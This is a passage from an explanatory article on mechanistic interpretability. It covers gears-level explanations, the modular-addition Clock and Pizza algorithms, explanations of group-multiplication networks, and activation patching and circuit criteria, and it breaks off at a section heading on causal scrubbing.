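# Gears-level understanding of neural networks: what it would take to explain their behaviour mechanistically

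## What is a gears-level explanation, and in what sense is a neural network a black box?

A gears-level explanation of a system names its parts and describes how they produce its behaviour. Anyone who can look inside the system can check the explanation, and may find it wrong even if it predicted the system's outward behaviour correctly. The phrase became popular on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on numbers that an automatic training process has set, rather than on instructions that a programmer wrote. Such networks now write software, hold conversations and prove theorems, but their developers predict what they will do mainly by testing them, and can seldom explain why they do it. Researchers have had this problem for decades. Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain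 a trained network by the computations its parts carry out.

People commonly call neural networks black boxes, even though a network's owner can print out every number in it. To see what the name could mean, we first need to say what an explanation adds to a good prediction.

### The gearbox

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, gave the standard illustration in *Gears vs Behavior* (2019). A sealed box has a crank on one side and a wheel on the other. Hundreds of teams compete to predict the wheel's rotation from the crank's, using hundreds of thousands of recorded turns, and the winning statistical model is almost perfectly accurate. But the box might hold a row of three gears or a row of five. Each meshing pair reverses the direction of rotation, so the wheel turns the same way as the crank in either box. If the first and last gears are the same sizes in both boxes, the wheel also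 turns at the same speed. The winning model therefore fits both boxes equally well, and more recordings of the same kind would not help distinguish them.

By Wentworth's criterion, a gears-level model includes falsifiable claims about a system's internals as well as its outward behaviour. A behavioural model only predicts outputs from inputs. Nobody can therefore learn a full gears-level model from inputs and outputs alone.

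Behaviour can still rule out some internals. If the wheel's motion depends only on what the crank is doing now, the box probably contains no flywheel. Background knowledge lets us infer more. In the nineteenth century the Swiss astronomer Rudolf Wolf rolled a pair of dice 20,000 times and found small but real biases. In 1979 the physicist E. T. Jaynes combined Wolf's counts with some facts about dice: they are roughly cubes, the pips remove a little material, and the last cut in making a die is hard to make even. Jaynes concluded that one die was slightly short along the axis between the 3 and the 4, and that the pips had shifted its centre of mass. Those two asymmetries accounted for all the bias in the counts. As Wentworth notes, anyone who found Wolf's die could check the claim about its length with callipers, which makes that claim gears-level.

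The metaphor itself is older than this criterion. Valentine, then at the Center for Applied Rationality, an organisation that runs workshops on reasoning, introduced it with three tests of how tightly the variables of a model constrain one another:

1. If a prediction of the model failed, how much else could one infer from the failure?
2. How incoherent is it to imagine that the model is accurate but that one of its variables has a different value?
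3. If one forgot the value of a variable, could one work it out again from the rest?

Adding 25 and 18 shows what Valentine meant. A pupil who carries the 1 only because the teacher said so can easily imagine the rule being different, and can't work it out again after forgetting it. A pupil who knows that the 1 stands for a ten would find a different rule absurd, and could easily work out the right one again.

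These tests are partly right but too permissive. The ideal gas law relates the pressure, volume, temperature and quantity of a gas. If you forgot one of the four, you could work it out from the other three, so the law does well on the second and third tests. Yet the entry on mechanistic explanation in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses the law as an example of a description that does not explain. The law states how gases behave but not why. Wentworth's criterion correctly rules it out, since it makes no claim about molecules that looking inside the gas could refute.

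### What knowledge of the inside is good for

Wentworth gives several reasons to look inside the box, even for someone who only cares about the wheel. The gears are a second source of evidence, which helps when recordings of behaviour are scarce. Looking at them can replace thousands of turns of the crank. Knowledge of the gears also carries over to conditions that nobody has recorded. If people turned the crank by hand in every recording, a statistical model of those recordings gives no basis for predicting what happens when a motor turns it. The system may also change. Suppose a switch on top of the box disconnects the gears, and nobody has ever used it. The recordings contain no information about its effect, but a person who can see inside can trace the switch to the gears it moves.

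The best-known case of such a failure involves the Phillips curve, a statistical relationship in economics. In the historical data, unemployment tended to be lower in years when inflation was higher. Many policymakers in the 1960s concluded that they could permanently lower unemployment by accepting somewhat higher inflation. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas used a small model to show how the historical relationship could hold even if no permanent tradeoff existed.

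In Lucas's model, many firms each see the price of their own product. When that price rises, a firm cannot tell whether its own market is doing well, which is a reason to produce more, or whether all prices are rising, which is not. It splits the difference. Lucas writes θ for the share of an unexpected price rise that firms attribute to their own market, and β for how strongly they respond to it. Averaged over all firms, this gives

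output = normal output + θβ × (actual inflation − expected inflation).

Suppose θβ is 0.5 and everybody expects 2% inflation (the numbers are only for illustration). In a year with 4% inflation, output is 0.5 × (4 − 2) = 1% above normal. An economist who plots many such years will find a stable line in which the output gap is half the inflation rate, minus one. If the central bank then decides to run inflation at 6% permanently, an economist using that line would predict output 2% above normal every year. But once people expect 6%, the equation gives 0.5 × (6 − 6) = 0, so output returns to normal while inflation stays at 6%. A policy that makes inflation more volatile would also change the slope, because θ depends on how erratic the general price level is compared with individual prices, and firms would respond less to any given surprise.

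Michael Bryan, in *The Great Inflation* (2013), a history published by the Federal Reserve, puts American inflation at 1% and unemployment at 5% in 1964. Ten years later inflation was over 12% and unemployment above 7%, and by the summer of 1980 they were near 14.5% and over 7.5%. The episode is not a clean test of the Phillips curve, because the price of oil quadrupled after October 1973 and tripled again from 1979, and costly oil raises prices and unemployment together. It matters more that the economists Edmund Phelps and Milton Friedman had warned in 1967 and 1968, before the oil shocks, that people would learn to expect inflation and that the curve would then shift. They worked this out by thinking about what workers and firms would do, and could not have learned it from a better fit to the old data.

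Wentworth oversimplifies a little in describing the failed models as having no gears. By Lucas's own account, the large forecasting models had separate equations for consumption, investment and wages, and economic theory suggested the form of each. The models failed because economists treated the coefficients in those equations as fixed, when the coefficients depended on what people expected the government to do. A model's named parts must therefore also stay the same when somebody changes something else, and this requirement will be hard to meet with neural networks.

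Lucas granted that the same models made good short-term forecasts, and he thought the forecasts would probably improve. But he argued that this success was no evidence that the models could evaluate a new policy. Wentworth likewise grants that behavioural models predict very well when data are abundant and conditions don't change. The theoretical ideal of such a model is Solomonoff induction, which weights every computable hypothesis by its simplicity and its fit to the data. Given enough data, its predictions are as good as any can be, and it needs no access to the internals of the system it predicts.

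Building a gears-level model also takes effort. *Gears-Level Models are Capital Investments*, by Wentworth, compares two ways to get through a maze. One can search for a path from start to finish, or look for a long chain of connected walls with a single gap, which every route from one side to the other must pass through. Finding the gap may take as long as solving the maze once, but it saves far more time than it takes if one has to make a hundred trips from different starting points. Whether a neural network is worth this effort depends on how many different questions people will want to ask about it, and on how far its future use will differ from the conditions it was tested in.

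### Degrees of gears, and the word "mechanistic"

Proponents of the idea disagree about whether a model can have gears to a greater or lesser degree. Wentworth thinks the distinction is all-or-nothing. If someone divides a sealed gearbox into two smaller ones and verifies that nothing else connects them, they can predict how one half will behave after a hammer hits the other, even without data on hammers. No model of the undivided box could do that. Valentine instead pictured a spectrum from unconnected facts to an axiomatic system. A participant in a 2021 LessWrong discussion, *Is “gears-level” just a synonym for “mechanistic”?*, added that a gear is a black box too, since one can reason about gears in a row without knowing whether they are made of steel or exist only in a computer simulation.

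Both sides have a point, and they differ little. Going from no internal structure to some is a real jump, and an explanation can still add much more structure after that. For neural networks, however, the all-or-nothing reading is too easy to satisfy to be useful. A diagram of a network's layers and connections is a true and refutable account of its internals, but it is equally true of the network before training, when its outputs are noise. An explanation of what the trained network does has to be much further along Valentine's spectrum than this diagram.

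Participants in the 2021 thread did not agree on an answer to the question in its title. Some proposed "causal" as the plainer word. Others objected that an explanation can have gears without involving causes. Someone who has followed a mathematical proof step by step understands the result in a way that someone who trusts an expert's word for it does not, but the difference has nothing to do with knowing causes. One contributor thought that "mechanistic" might be too broad, since people also apply it to a single neat equation with no moving parts.

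Philosophers of science use the word "mechanism" more strictly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives a widely accepted minimal definition: a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose activities, interactions and organisation are responsible for that phenomenon. A single equation with no parts does not qualify. Because a mechanism is always for a particular phenomenon, the question "how does this network work?" is incomplete until someone specifies which behaviour to explain. Organisation matters because a clock with its parts shuffled does not keep time, unlike a heap of sand, whose mass is the sum of the masses of its grains however they are arranged.

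Some philosophers require more of a mechanism than the minimal definition does. James Woodward required that we can change each component independently of the others, and Stuart Glennan that we can, in principle, take a part out and study it elsewhere. The minimal definition omits both requirements because some biological mechanisms do not meet them, and trained networks may not either. With that reservation, "gears-level" and "mechanistic" mean the same thing for a neural network, which has parts and runs as a physical process.

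### The parts of a neural network

The basic unit of a network is the neuron. It takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. A common choice is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the neuron's activation on that input. The constants can be counted as weights too. The weights stay fixed after training, while the activations vary with the input. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's activations as its input. Layers between the input and the final output are called hidden layers, although they can be inspected.

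Training usually starts from random weights. A formula called the loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones on a set of examples, and the training program works out, for every weight at once, how the loss would change if that weight went up a little. The list of all these rates of change is the gradient. The program then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

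new weights = old weights − η × gradient of the loss,

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. This is gradient descent, and a large network goes through a great many such steps. The rule contains no term for whether a person could make sense of the result.

Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, are mostly transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. This vector is called the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds its output to it, so the final vector is a sum of contributions from all the layers. Attention layers alternate with feed-forward layers, also called MLP layers. An attention layer moves information between tokens. For each token, it computes how much to draw on every earlier token and adds the resulting mixture to the stream. A feed-forward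 layer works on each token's vector separately, and "neuron" in a transformer normally means a hidden unit in one of these layers. The model uses the last token's final vector to compute a probability for every possible next token.

In ablation, researchers remove a part of the network, or replace its activation with zero or an average value, and see how the output changes to learn what that part contributes. This is roughly like pulling a gear out of a gearbox, and it is the simplest of several ways to test an explanation.

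### Two networks that compute XOR

The function XOR shows the gearbox problem in a very small network. It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and gives 1 exactly when they differ. No linear formula computes it. For any formula of the form *ax₁ + bx₂ + c*, the outputs on (0,0) and (1,1) have the same sum as the outputs on (0,1) and (1,0), but for XOR the first pair sums to 0 and the second to 2. Chao Ma (2025) explains this geometrically in *Goodfellow Deep Learning*, a set of notes on a standard textbook: the two inputs with answer 1 sit at opposite corners of a square, and no single straight line separates them from the other two. A hidden layer with two ReLU neurons is enough to compute XOR, and there is more than one way to do it.

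Network A has the hidden units ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), and its output is the first minus twice the second. The first unit counts how many inputs are on. The second is active only when both inputs are on, and subtracting twice its value cancels the count. Network B has the hidden units ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁), and its output is their sum. Its first unit is active only when x₁ is on and x₂ is off, and its second only when x₂ is on and x₁ is off.

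| Input (x₁, x₂) | A: hidden units → output | A without its second unit | B: hidden units → output | B without its second unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0, 0 → 0 | 0 | 0, 0 → 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1, 0 → 1 | 1 | 0, 1 → 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1, 0 → 1 | 1 | 1, 0 → 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2, 1 → 0 | 2 | 0, 0 → 0 | 0 |

The networks agree on all four inputs, so a behavioural model that reproduces the truth table fits both perfectly. Ablating the second unit in each network makes them fail on different inputs. Network A fails only on (1,1), where it outputs 2, and network B fails only on (0,1), where it outputs 0. Anyone who understood the two designs could have predicted both failures without running either network.

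The networks also give different outputs for inputs outside the table. On (½, ½), network A gives 1 and network B gives 0. On (2, 0), A gives 0 and B gives 2. As with the motor on the crank, perfect results on the four tested inputs don't guarantee agreement on others.

A patient tester might therefore tell A from B by behaviour alone, which was impossible with the two gearboxes. A third network is closer to the gearbox case. It replaces A's first unit with two identical copies, each of which counts half as much towards the output. It matches A on every input, including fractions and negative numbers, so no test of inputs and outputs could distinguish the two. The difference is obvious from the weights, however, and it affects what happens when a unit is removed. Removing one of the copies lowers the new network's output on (0,1) to ½, while removing the original unit from A lowers it to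 0.

### Every weight is visible

Anyone who has a neural network's file can look inside it in this way, so it is puzzling that networks are called black boxes. Economists cannot read off the expectations of every firm, and neuroscientists can record only a small fraction of the cells in a living human brain. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) points out that deep learning researchers, by contrast, can record every weight, activation and gradient in a network, and that they know the equations of its training exactly, because people wrote them. It describes the obstacle as "not opacity, but complexity". The paper is about a theory of training, but this point applies equally to a trained network.

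Under a literal reading of Wentworth's criterion, even the complete list of weights is a gears-level model. It consists of claims about the internals, and anyone can use it to predict the effects of strange inputs and missing parts correctly by running the network. But each prediction takes a separate run, as in testing, and the list gives no general reason why the network behaves as it does. Valentine's third test shows the difference between having the weights and understanding the network. Someone who understands network A but forgets the factor of minus two can recover it, because on (1,1) the first unit gives 2, the second gives 1, and the answer has to be 0. Nobody could do this for a weight picked at random from a large language model. Reading a hundred billion weights at one per second would take more than three thousand years, and the reader would still not know what larger parts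 they form. Understanding the network requires a description with few enough parts to reason about and enough accuracy to predict what happens when one of them changes.

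## Has any neural network been explained from its weights?

Researchers have explained a few networks almost completely, all of them tiny. The standard example is a one-layer transformer that adds numbers modulo 113, which means the count returns to 0 after 112. Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out how it does this from its weights and activations in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). They needed to know what the finished network computes in order to understand grokking, in which a network generalises, often suddenly, long after it has fitted its training data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, still describes their analysis as recovering the learned algorithm, although later work has complicated their explanation.

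The network takes the tokens *a*, *b* and "=" as input and gives a score to each of the 113 possible answers. Its attention layer has four parallel heads, and its feed-forward layer has 512 neurons. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of them, and after about 10,000 passes through this training set it answered nearly all the others correctly too.

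### Addition by rotation

Imagine the numbers 0 to 112 spaced evenly around a circle. To add *b* to *a*, rotate *a*'s point by *b*'s angle. Going past a full turn takes care of starting again at 0. The network does this with sines and cosines:

1. The embedding, a table with one vector for each token, turns the inputs into cos(*wa*), sin(*wa*), cos(*wb*) and sin(*wb*). Here *w* = 2π*k*/113, and the frequency *k* is the number of times the sequence 0 to 112 winds around the circle.
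2. The attention and feed-forward layers combine these using two school identities: cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*), and sin(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*).
3. For each possible answer *c*, the output weights compute cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)), which equals cos(*w*(*a*+*b*))cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a*+*b*))sin(*wc*). It reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer.
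4. The network does all this at several frequencies and adds up the results. The answer with the highest total wins.

The sum is short enough to do by hand modulo 7. Take 3 + 5, which is 8 and therefore 1. With *k* = 1, each step around the circle is about 51.4°. The cosine and sine for 3 are −0.90 and 0.43, and for 5 they are −0.22 and −0.97. The first identity gives (−0.90)(−0.22) − (0.43)(−0.97) ≈ 0.62, and the second gives (0.43)(−0.22) + (−0.90)(−0.97) ≈ 0.78. These are the cosine and sine of 51.4°, which is the angle for 1. Step 3 then scores the seven possible answers:

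| Possible answer *c* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score at *k* = 1 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| Score at *k* = 2 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Total | 0.40 | 2 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |

One frequency is enough to pick the right answer, but only by a margin of 0.38. A second frequency raises the margin to 1.60. The extra frequencies matter much more modulo 113. At *k* = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the right one. The same wrong answer scores −0.990 at *k* = 35, so adding the two scores rules it out. An answer that is wrong by 16 scores high at both frequencies (0.994 and 0.961), and a third frequency, 52, is needed to lower its total.

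### The evidence for the algorithm

The first clue was that everything in the network was periodic. A Fourier transform rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves, here with 56 possible frequencies. Only six had a noticeable size in the embedding, and later parts of the network used five of those: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

Nanda and colleagues then examined the weights that turn the 512 neurons into 113 scores. Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, reproduced these weights with an error below 0.55% of their size. The projections of the neurons' activations onto these directions matched the identities from step 2 almost exactly. At frequency 14, for example, one projection was mostly 44.6 cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − 43.6 sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*), and the identity requires the two coefficients to be equal and opposite. Across the ten directions, the predicted formula explained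 between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variance. A formula with five fitted coefficients explained 95% of the variance in the roughly 1.44 million scores that the network produces over all possible questions.

Most individual neurons also fitted the explanation. For 433 of the 512, a quadratic formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency explained more than 85% of the variance in the neuron's activation.

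A formula can fit well and still miss what affects the output, so the researchers tested theirs by ablation. Replacing the 433 neurons' activations with the fitted formulas raised the loss by only 3% and left the accuracy unchanged. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss significantly, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%. Keeping only the ten directions in the neurons' activations halved the loss. Keeping everything but those ten raised it from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving every answer the same probability.

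Four more networks, each trained from different random starting weights, used the same algorithm with three or four frequencies each. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) also reports the algorithm in a recurrent network, an older design that reads its input one step at a time.

However, the account did not fully explain how the network does the multiplication in step 2. A ReLU neuron cannot directly multiply its inputs. An attention head can, because it scales one input-dependent quantity by another. Nanda and colleagues found two heads doing this, one at frequency 35 and one at 52. The other two heads only made the waves larger, so the neurons had to produce the products at frequencies 14, 41 and 42. The quadratic formulas describe those neurons' outputs, but not how the neurons multiply.

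### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this algorithm the Clock and asked whether networks always find it. They trained two small transformers to add modulo 59. One was standard, and the other had its attention weights fixed at a constant, so its attention layer could add the vectors for *a* and *b* but not multiply them. Both learned the task perfectly.

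The network with constant attention used a method that Zhong and colleagues called the Pizza. It takes the point midway between *a* and *b*, which usually lies inside the circle. All pairs with the same answer have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to find the line, or the pair of opposite pizza slices around it, where the midpoint lies. Absolute values are enough for this, and two ReLU neurons can compute one, since |*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*). The resulting score for an answer *c* is approximately

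|cos(*w*(*a*−*b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)).

This is the Clock's score multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the centre. Modulo 7, the sums 4 + 4, 0 + 1, 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 all equal 1. At *k* = 1 the Clock gives the right answer a score of 1 in all four cases, whereas the Pizza gives it 1, 0.90, 0.62 and 0.22, because the two points are further apart in each successive sum. The worst case is a pair of opposite points, such as 1 and 7 or 2 and 8 on an ordinary clock face. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, so the midpoint can't distinguish a sum of 8 from a sum of 10. Other frequencies have to make up for this. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the Pizza network's embedding to one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, and with three circles it got 91.4%.

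When Zhong and colleagues isolated each circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in this network's scores, and the Clock formula only about 75%. They varied the attention gradually between constant and standard and found a sharp switch from Pizza to Clock. They also found networks that used neither algorithm. Only 34% of their one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in clean circles. Others placed them along lines or three-dimensional curves, and the researchers left those algorithms for later study.

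Two years later, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) questioned in *On the geometry and topology of representations* whether the Clock occurs at all. They downloaded two of Zhong's trained networks, one of each kind, and grouped the neurons by frequency. In both networks, more than 99% of the variance in the inputs to a group of neurons lay in two dimensions, and the points formed the disc of midpoints that defines the Pizza. They conclude that the Clock circuit is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. This is strong evidence about the neurons' inputs, but it doesn't by itself explain why the score for the right answer depended heavily on *a* − *b* in one of Zhong's networks and much less in the other.

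The same group had already proposed a more abstract description that covers both. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) found that the input to a first-layer neuron is nearly always a sum of a wave in *a* and a wave in *b*, with no products. This is compatible with the quadratic formulas of Nanda and colleagues, which were fitted to the neurons' outputs instead. A neuron cuts off the negative part of its input, which creates product terms and partly explains how neurons multiply.

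The abstract algorithm described by McCracken and colleagues is an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. A prime modulus such as 59 has no smaller factors to use in this way, so each frequency instead narrows the answer down to numbers that lie close together on its own circle. Only the right answer scores well on every circle. McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By their formula, four random frequencies modulo 113 give at least an even chance that the right answer beats every other by more than a tenth of its own score. Modulo 1,130, the formula gives six. Networks of several designs closely followed the predicted logarithmic curve. Modulo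 66, which has smaller factors, the networks tended to use frequencies that match those factors.

So whether Clock and Pizza are two algorithms or one depends on the level of detail. McCracken and colleagues compare them to two programs that implement the same search method with different data structures. Their abstract template fits more networks but gives less information about each one. For example, we can use the Pizza formula, but not the template, to predict which sums a damaged network will get wrong.

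Some basic questions stayed open. McCracken and colleagues did not know why a network with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding uses every possible frequency, while one with an extra layer or a trainable embedding uses only a handful. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) traces a network's frequencies to its random starting weights. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) argues that earlier work had not fully explained why training produces waves, since a network's ability to add with waves doesn't mean that gradient descent must find them.

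### Two explanations of the same permutation networks

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set whose elements combine in pairs to give elements of the set, and in which every element has an inverse that undoes it. The 120 ways of rearranging five objects form another group, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks with one hidden layer on this and several other groups, and argued that the networks all use a general form of the Clock.

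Their proposal uses representations, which assign a matrix to each element so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the elements. The network looks up the matrices for *a* and *b*, multiplies them, and then multiplies the result by the matrix for the inverse of each possible answer *c*. The score for *c* is the sum of the final matrix's diagonal entries, which is largest when *c* is the right answer. For modular addition the matrices are rotations, and the sum is 2cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)), the same formula as before. In a network trained on rearrangements, two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the scores. Removing the product matrix of the more important representation from the neurons' activations raised the loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55.

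Stander, Yu and colleagues repeated the setup in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) and reached a different conclusion. They noticed that each input contributed only a few distinct values to a neuron. For example, a neuron might test whether two rearrangements together move object 1 to place 5. The first rearrangement moves object 1 to an intermediate place and contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on which place that is. The second contributes −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4, depending on the place from which it moves an object to place 5. The two contributions cancel exactly when these places match, which means that object 1 ends up in place 5. The rearrangements that pass such a test form what mathematicians call a coset. Enough of these tests together identify the answer without multiplying matrices.

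On this account, a neuron tests whether the sum is zero. ReLU also turns negative sums into zero, so the test sometimes appears to succeed when it has failed. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value should therefore help, even though the networks were trained with ReLU. When Stander and colleagues tried this on 128 networks, the average loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. Flipping the sign of both contributions changed nothing, as they expected, and flipping only one reduced accuracy to zero. They argued that the matrix account gives no reason to expect the improvement from absolute values, and that most of the evidence for matrices fits cosets equally well.

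Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, concluded that both teams had found real patterns in single neurons, but that neither had explained how the neurons work together. In their account, the network uses a small set of vectors that the matrices only reorder. This also explained why the networks learned one four-dimensional representation much more often than another, which Chughtai and colleagues had left unexplained. Wu and colleagues calculated that a complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons for the common representation and at least 100 for the rare one.

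Even so, they claimed to understand only about half of the 100 networks they trained, because their attempt to turn the explanation into a proof of each network's accuracy failed for the rest. They also repeated Stander's interventions on a network where the coset account could not be true, and got results in the same direction as before. The absolute-value result is therefore weaker support for the coset account than it first seems.

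McCracken and colleagues later conjectured that approximate cosets will appear in networks trained on any group, but they had not tested groups between the simplest and the most complicated. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) extends the theory of how networks learn representations to cover every finite group.

### What looking inside added

These networks were unusually easy to study. The researchers knew exactly what function each one computed, had only one behaviour to explain, and could run the network on every possible input. They also had a short list of parts to look for from the mathematics: 56 frequencies for addition modulo 113, or 156 subgroups for rearrangements of five objects. Stander and colleagues could therefore check every subgroup against every neuron. The work still took a lot of manual effort, and two competent teams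 disagreed about what the same kind of network was doing.

By the gears criterion, the explanations were useful for predicting what happens when somebody changes the network. Zhong's formulas correctly predicted that a Pizza network reduced to one circle would fail at particular values of *a* − *b* and that a Clock network would not. Tests of the intact networks could not have shown this, because both got every sum right. The explanations did not help anyone predict the intact networks' answers, because the behavioural model "*a* + *b* modulo 113" is already nearly perfect and testing all 12,769 questions would reveal any exceptions.

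Some of the evidence didn't require looking inside the network. As Chughtai and colleagues point out, anyone who can see a network's scores can check a formula for them. A tester with all 59 scores, rather than just the winning answer, would have a good chance of telling Zhong's two networks apart. Some of the ablations were also weaker tests than they appear. Nanda and colleagues found the five frequencies by inspecting the network, so removing them confirmed that they mattered but didn't test a prediction of which frequencies the network would use.

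The explanation of the addition network does well on Valentine's third test, which is whether someone could work out a forgotten part from the rest. Someone who forgot the minus sign in the first identity, or the output weights for frequency 14, could reconstruct them. They could not reconstruct which frequencies the network uses, because nothing in the algorithm favours that set over the 2, 9, 19 and 31 used by a second network, trained the same way from different random weights.

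## How can one tell whether an explanation is right and complete?

The two teams that studied permutation networks explained them differently, and most of their evidence fitted both explanations. Tests of an explanation differ greatly in how many mistakes they would catch. The weakest show only that some part of the network matters, while the strictest turn the explanation into a proof about every possible input.

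We can compare them on a made-up network that reads three dice and outputs 1 (yes) if the first or second shows more than 3, and 0 (no) otherwise. Part A outputs 1 if the first die is above 3 and 0 otherwise, and part B does the same for the second die. Part C copies the third die. Part D receives all three results, ignores C, and outputs 1 if A or B is 1, and 0 otherwise. We know this because we designed the network, but a researcher who came across it would have to work it out.

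### Activation patching

Ablating a part shows whether the network needs it for anything. Activation patching is more selective. Researchers run the network on two inputs that differ in one respect, copy some activations from one run into the other, and see how the output changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Copying activations from a run on "The Louvre is in" shows which parts carry information about the landmark, since the two sentences are otherwise the same. Copying activations from an Italian version would show which parts carry information about the language.

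The usual measure is the right answer's lead, meaning the score the model gives to the right answer minus the score it gives to the wrong one. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) recommends it over the right answer's probability, which can fail to reveal parts that work against that answer. Researchers often rescale the lead, as in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024):

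effect = (patched lead − corrupted lead) / (clean lead − corrupted lead).

The clean run uses the original input and the corrupted run uses the changed one. An effect of 1 means the patched network behaves as it does in the clean run, and 0 means it behaves as it does in the corrupted run. Suppose Rome's score is 3 higher than Paris's in the clean run and 5 lower in the corrupted run. A patch that leaves Rome's score 1 lower than Paris's has an effect of (−1 + 5) / (3 + 5) = 0.5.

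One can copy clean activations into the corrupted run to see what restores the right answer, or copy corrupted activations into the clean run to see what breaks it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that these two experiments are not symmetric. In the dice network, suppose the clean roll is (5, 6, 2) and the corrupted roll is (1, 2, 4). The table shows the effect of patching each part, using D's output in place of the lead. It also covers a variant of the network that outputs yes only if both dice are above 3.

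| Patched part | "Or" network: clean into corrupted | "Or" network: corrupted into clean | "And" network: clean into corrupted | "And" network: corrupted into clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the "or" network, corrupting A or B alone doesn't change the answer, because the other still produces a yes. A researcher who only corrupted parts of the clean run would conclude that neither matters. In the "and" network, restoring A or B alone doesn't restore the answer, so a researcher has to corrupt parts of the clean run to find them. D restores the answer by itself in both networks only because its clean activation already contains the results of A and B.

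Language models contain redundancy similar to that of the "or" network. When researchers disable some attention heads, others partly compensate. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which this made up for about 70% of what was lost, so the disabled part appeared less than a third as important as it was. Patching also finds only the parts that handle the difference between the two chosen inputs. If both rolls had a 5 on the first die, patching A would change nothing in either network.

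### Faithful, complete and minimal circuits

Patching can produce a list of parts that matter, but the list may be incomplete. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, proposed three criteria for a circuit, a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. They measure the average performance of the whole network and of the circuit alone, with everything else knocked out.

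- **Faithfulness:** the circuit alone performs about as well as the whole network.
- **Completeness:** the two still perform alike after one removes the same parts from both, whichever parts of the circuit those are.
- **Minimality:** every part of the circuit makes a difference, at least once certain other parts are gone.

Suppose a researcher tests the dice network only on rolls in which the first two dice are both above 3, and knocks out a part by setting its output to 0. A and D alone output yes every time, so they form a perfectly faithful circuit. But the circuit is incomplete, because if we remove A from both the circuit and the network, the circuit outputs no while the network still outputs yes because of B. All four parts together are complete but not minimal, since removing C never changes anything. A, B and D together meet all three criteria. A belongs in this circuit even though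 it seems useless while B is there, because it becomes essential when B is gone.

Wang and colleagues applied the criteria to GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". They found a circuit of 26 heads for this task. In the whole model, the right name's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) was on average 3.56 higher than the wrong name's. With the circuit alone, this difference was 0.46 smaller, or 87% of the whole model's.

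Completeness was a harder test. When Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads, or all heads of one kind, the circuit and the model still performed similarly. But a search that picked heads one by one to maximize the difference between them found sets whose removal left a gap of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the original lead. Testing faithfulness alone would not have revealed this. A simpler circuit, without the backup heads and the heads that lower the right name's score, came within 0.1 of the whole model but was easily shown to be incomplete.

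A circuit can also be unfaithful by performing a task better than the full model does. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), a circuit of 189 heads did better alone than the intact model. Some of the omitted parts must therefore make the model worse at the task, and a full explanation of the model's behaviour would have to include them.

### Causal scrubbing

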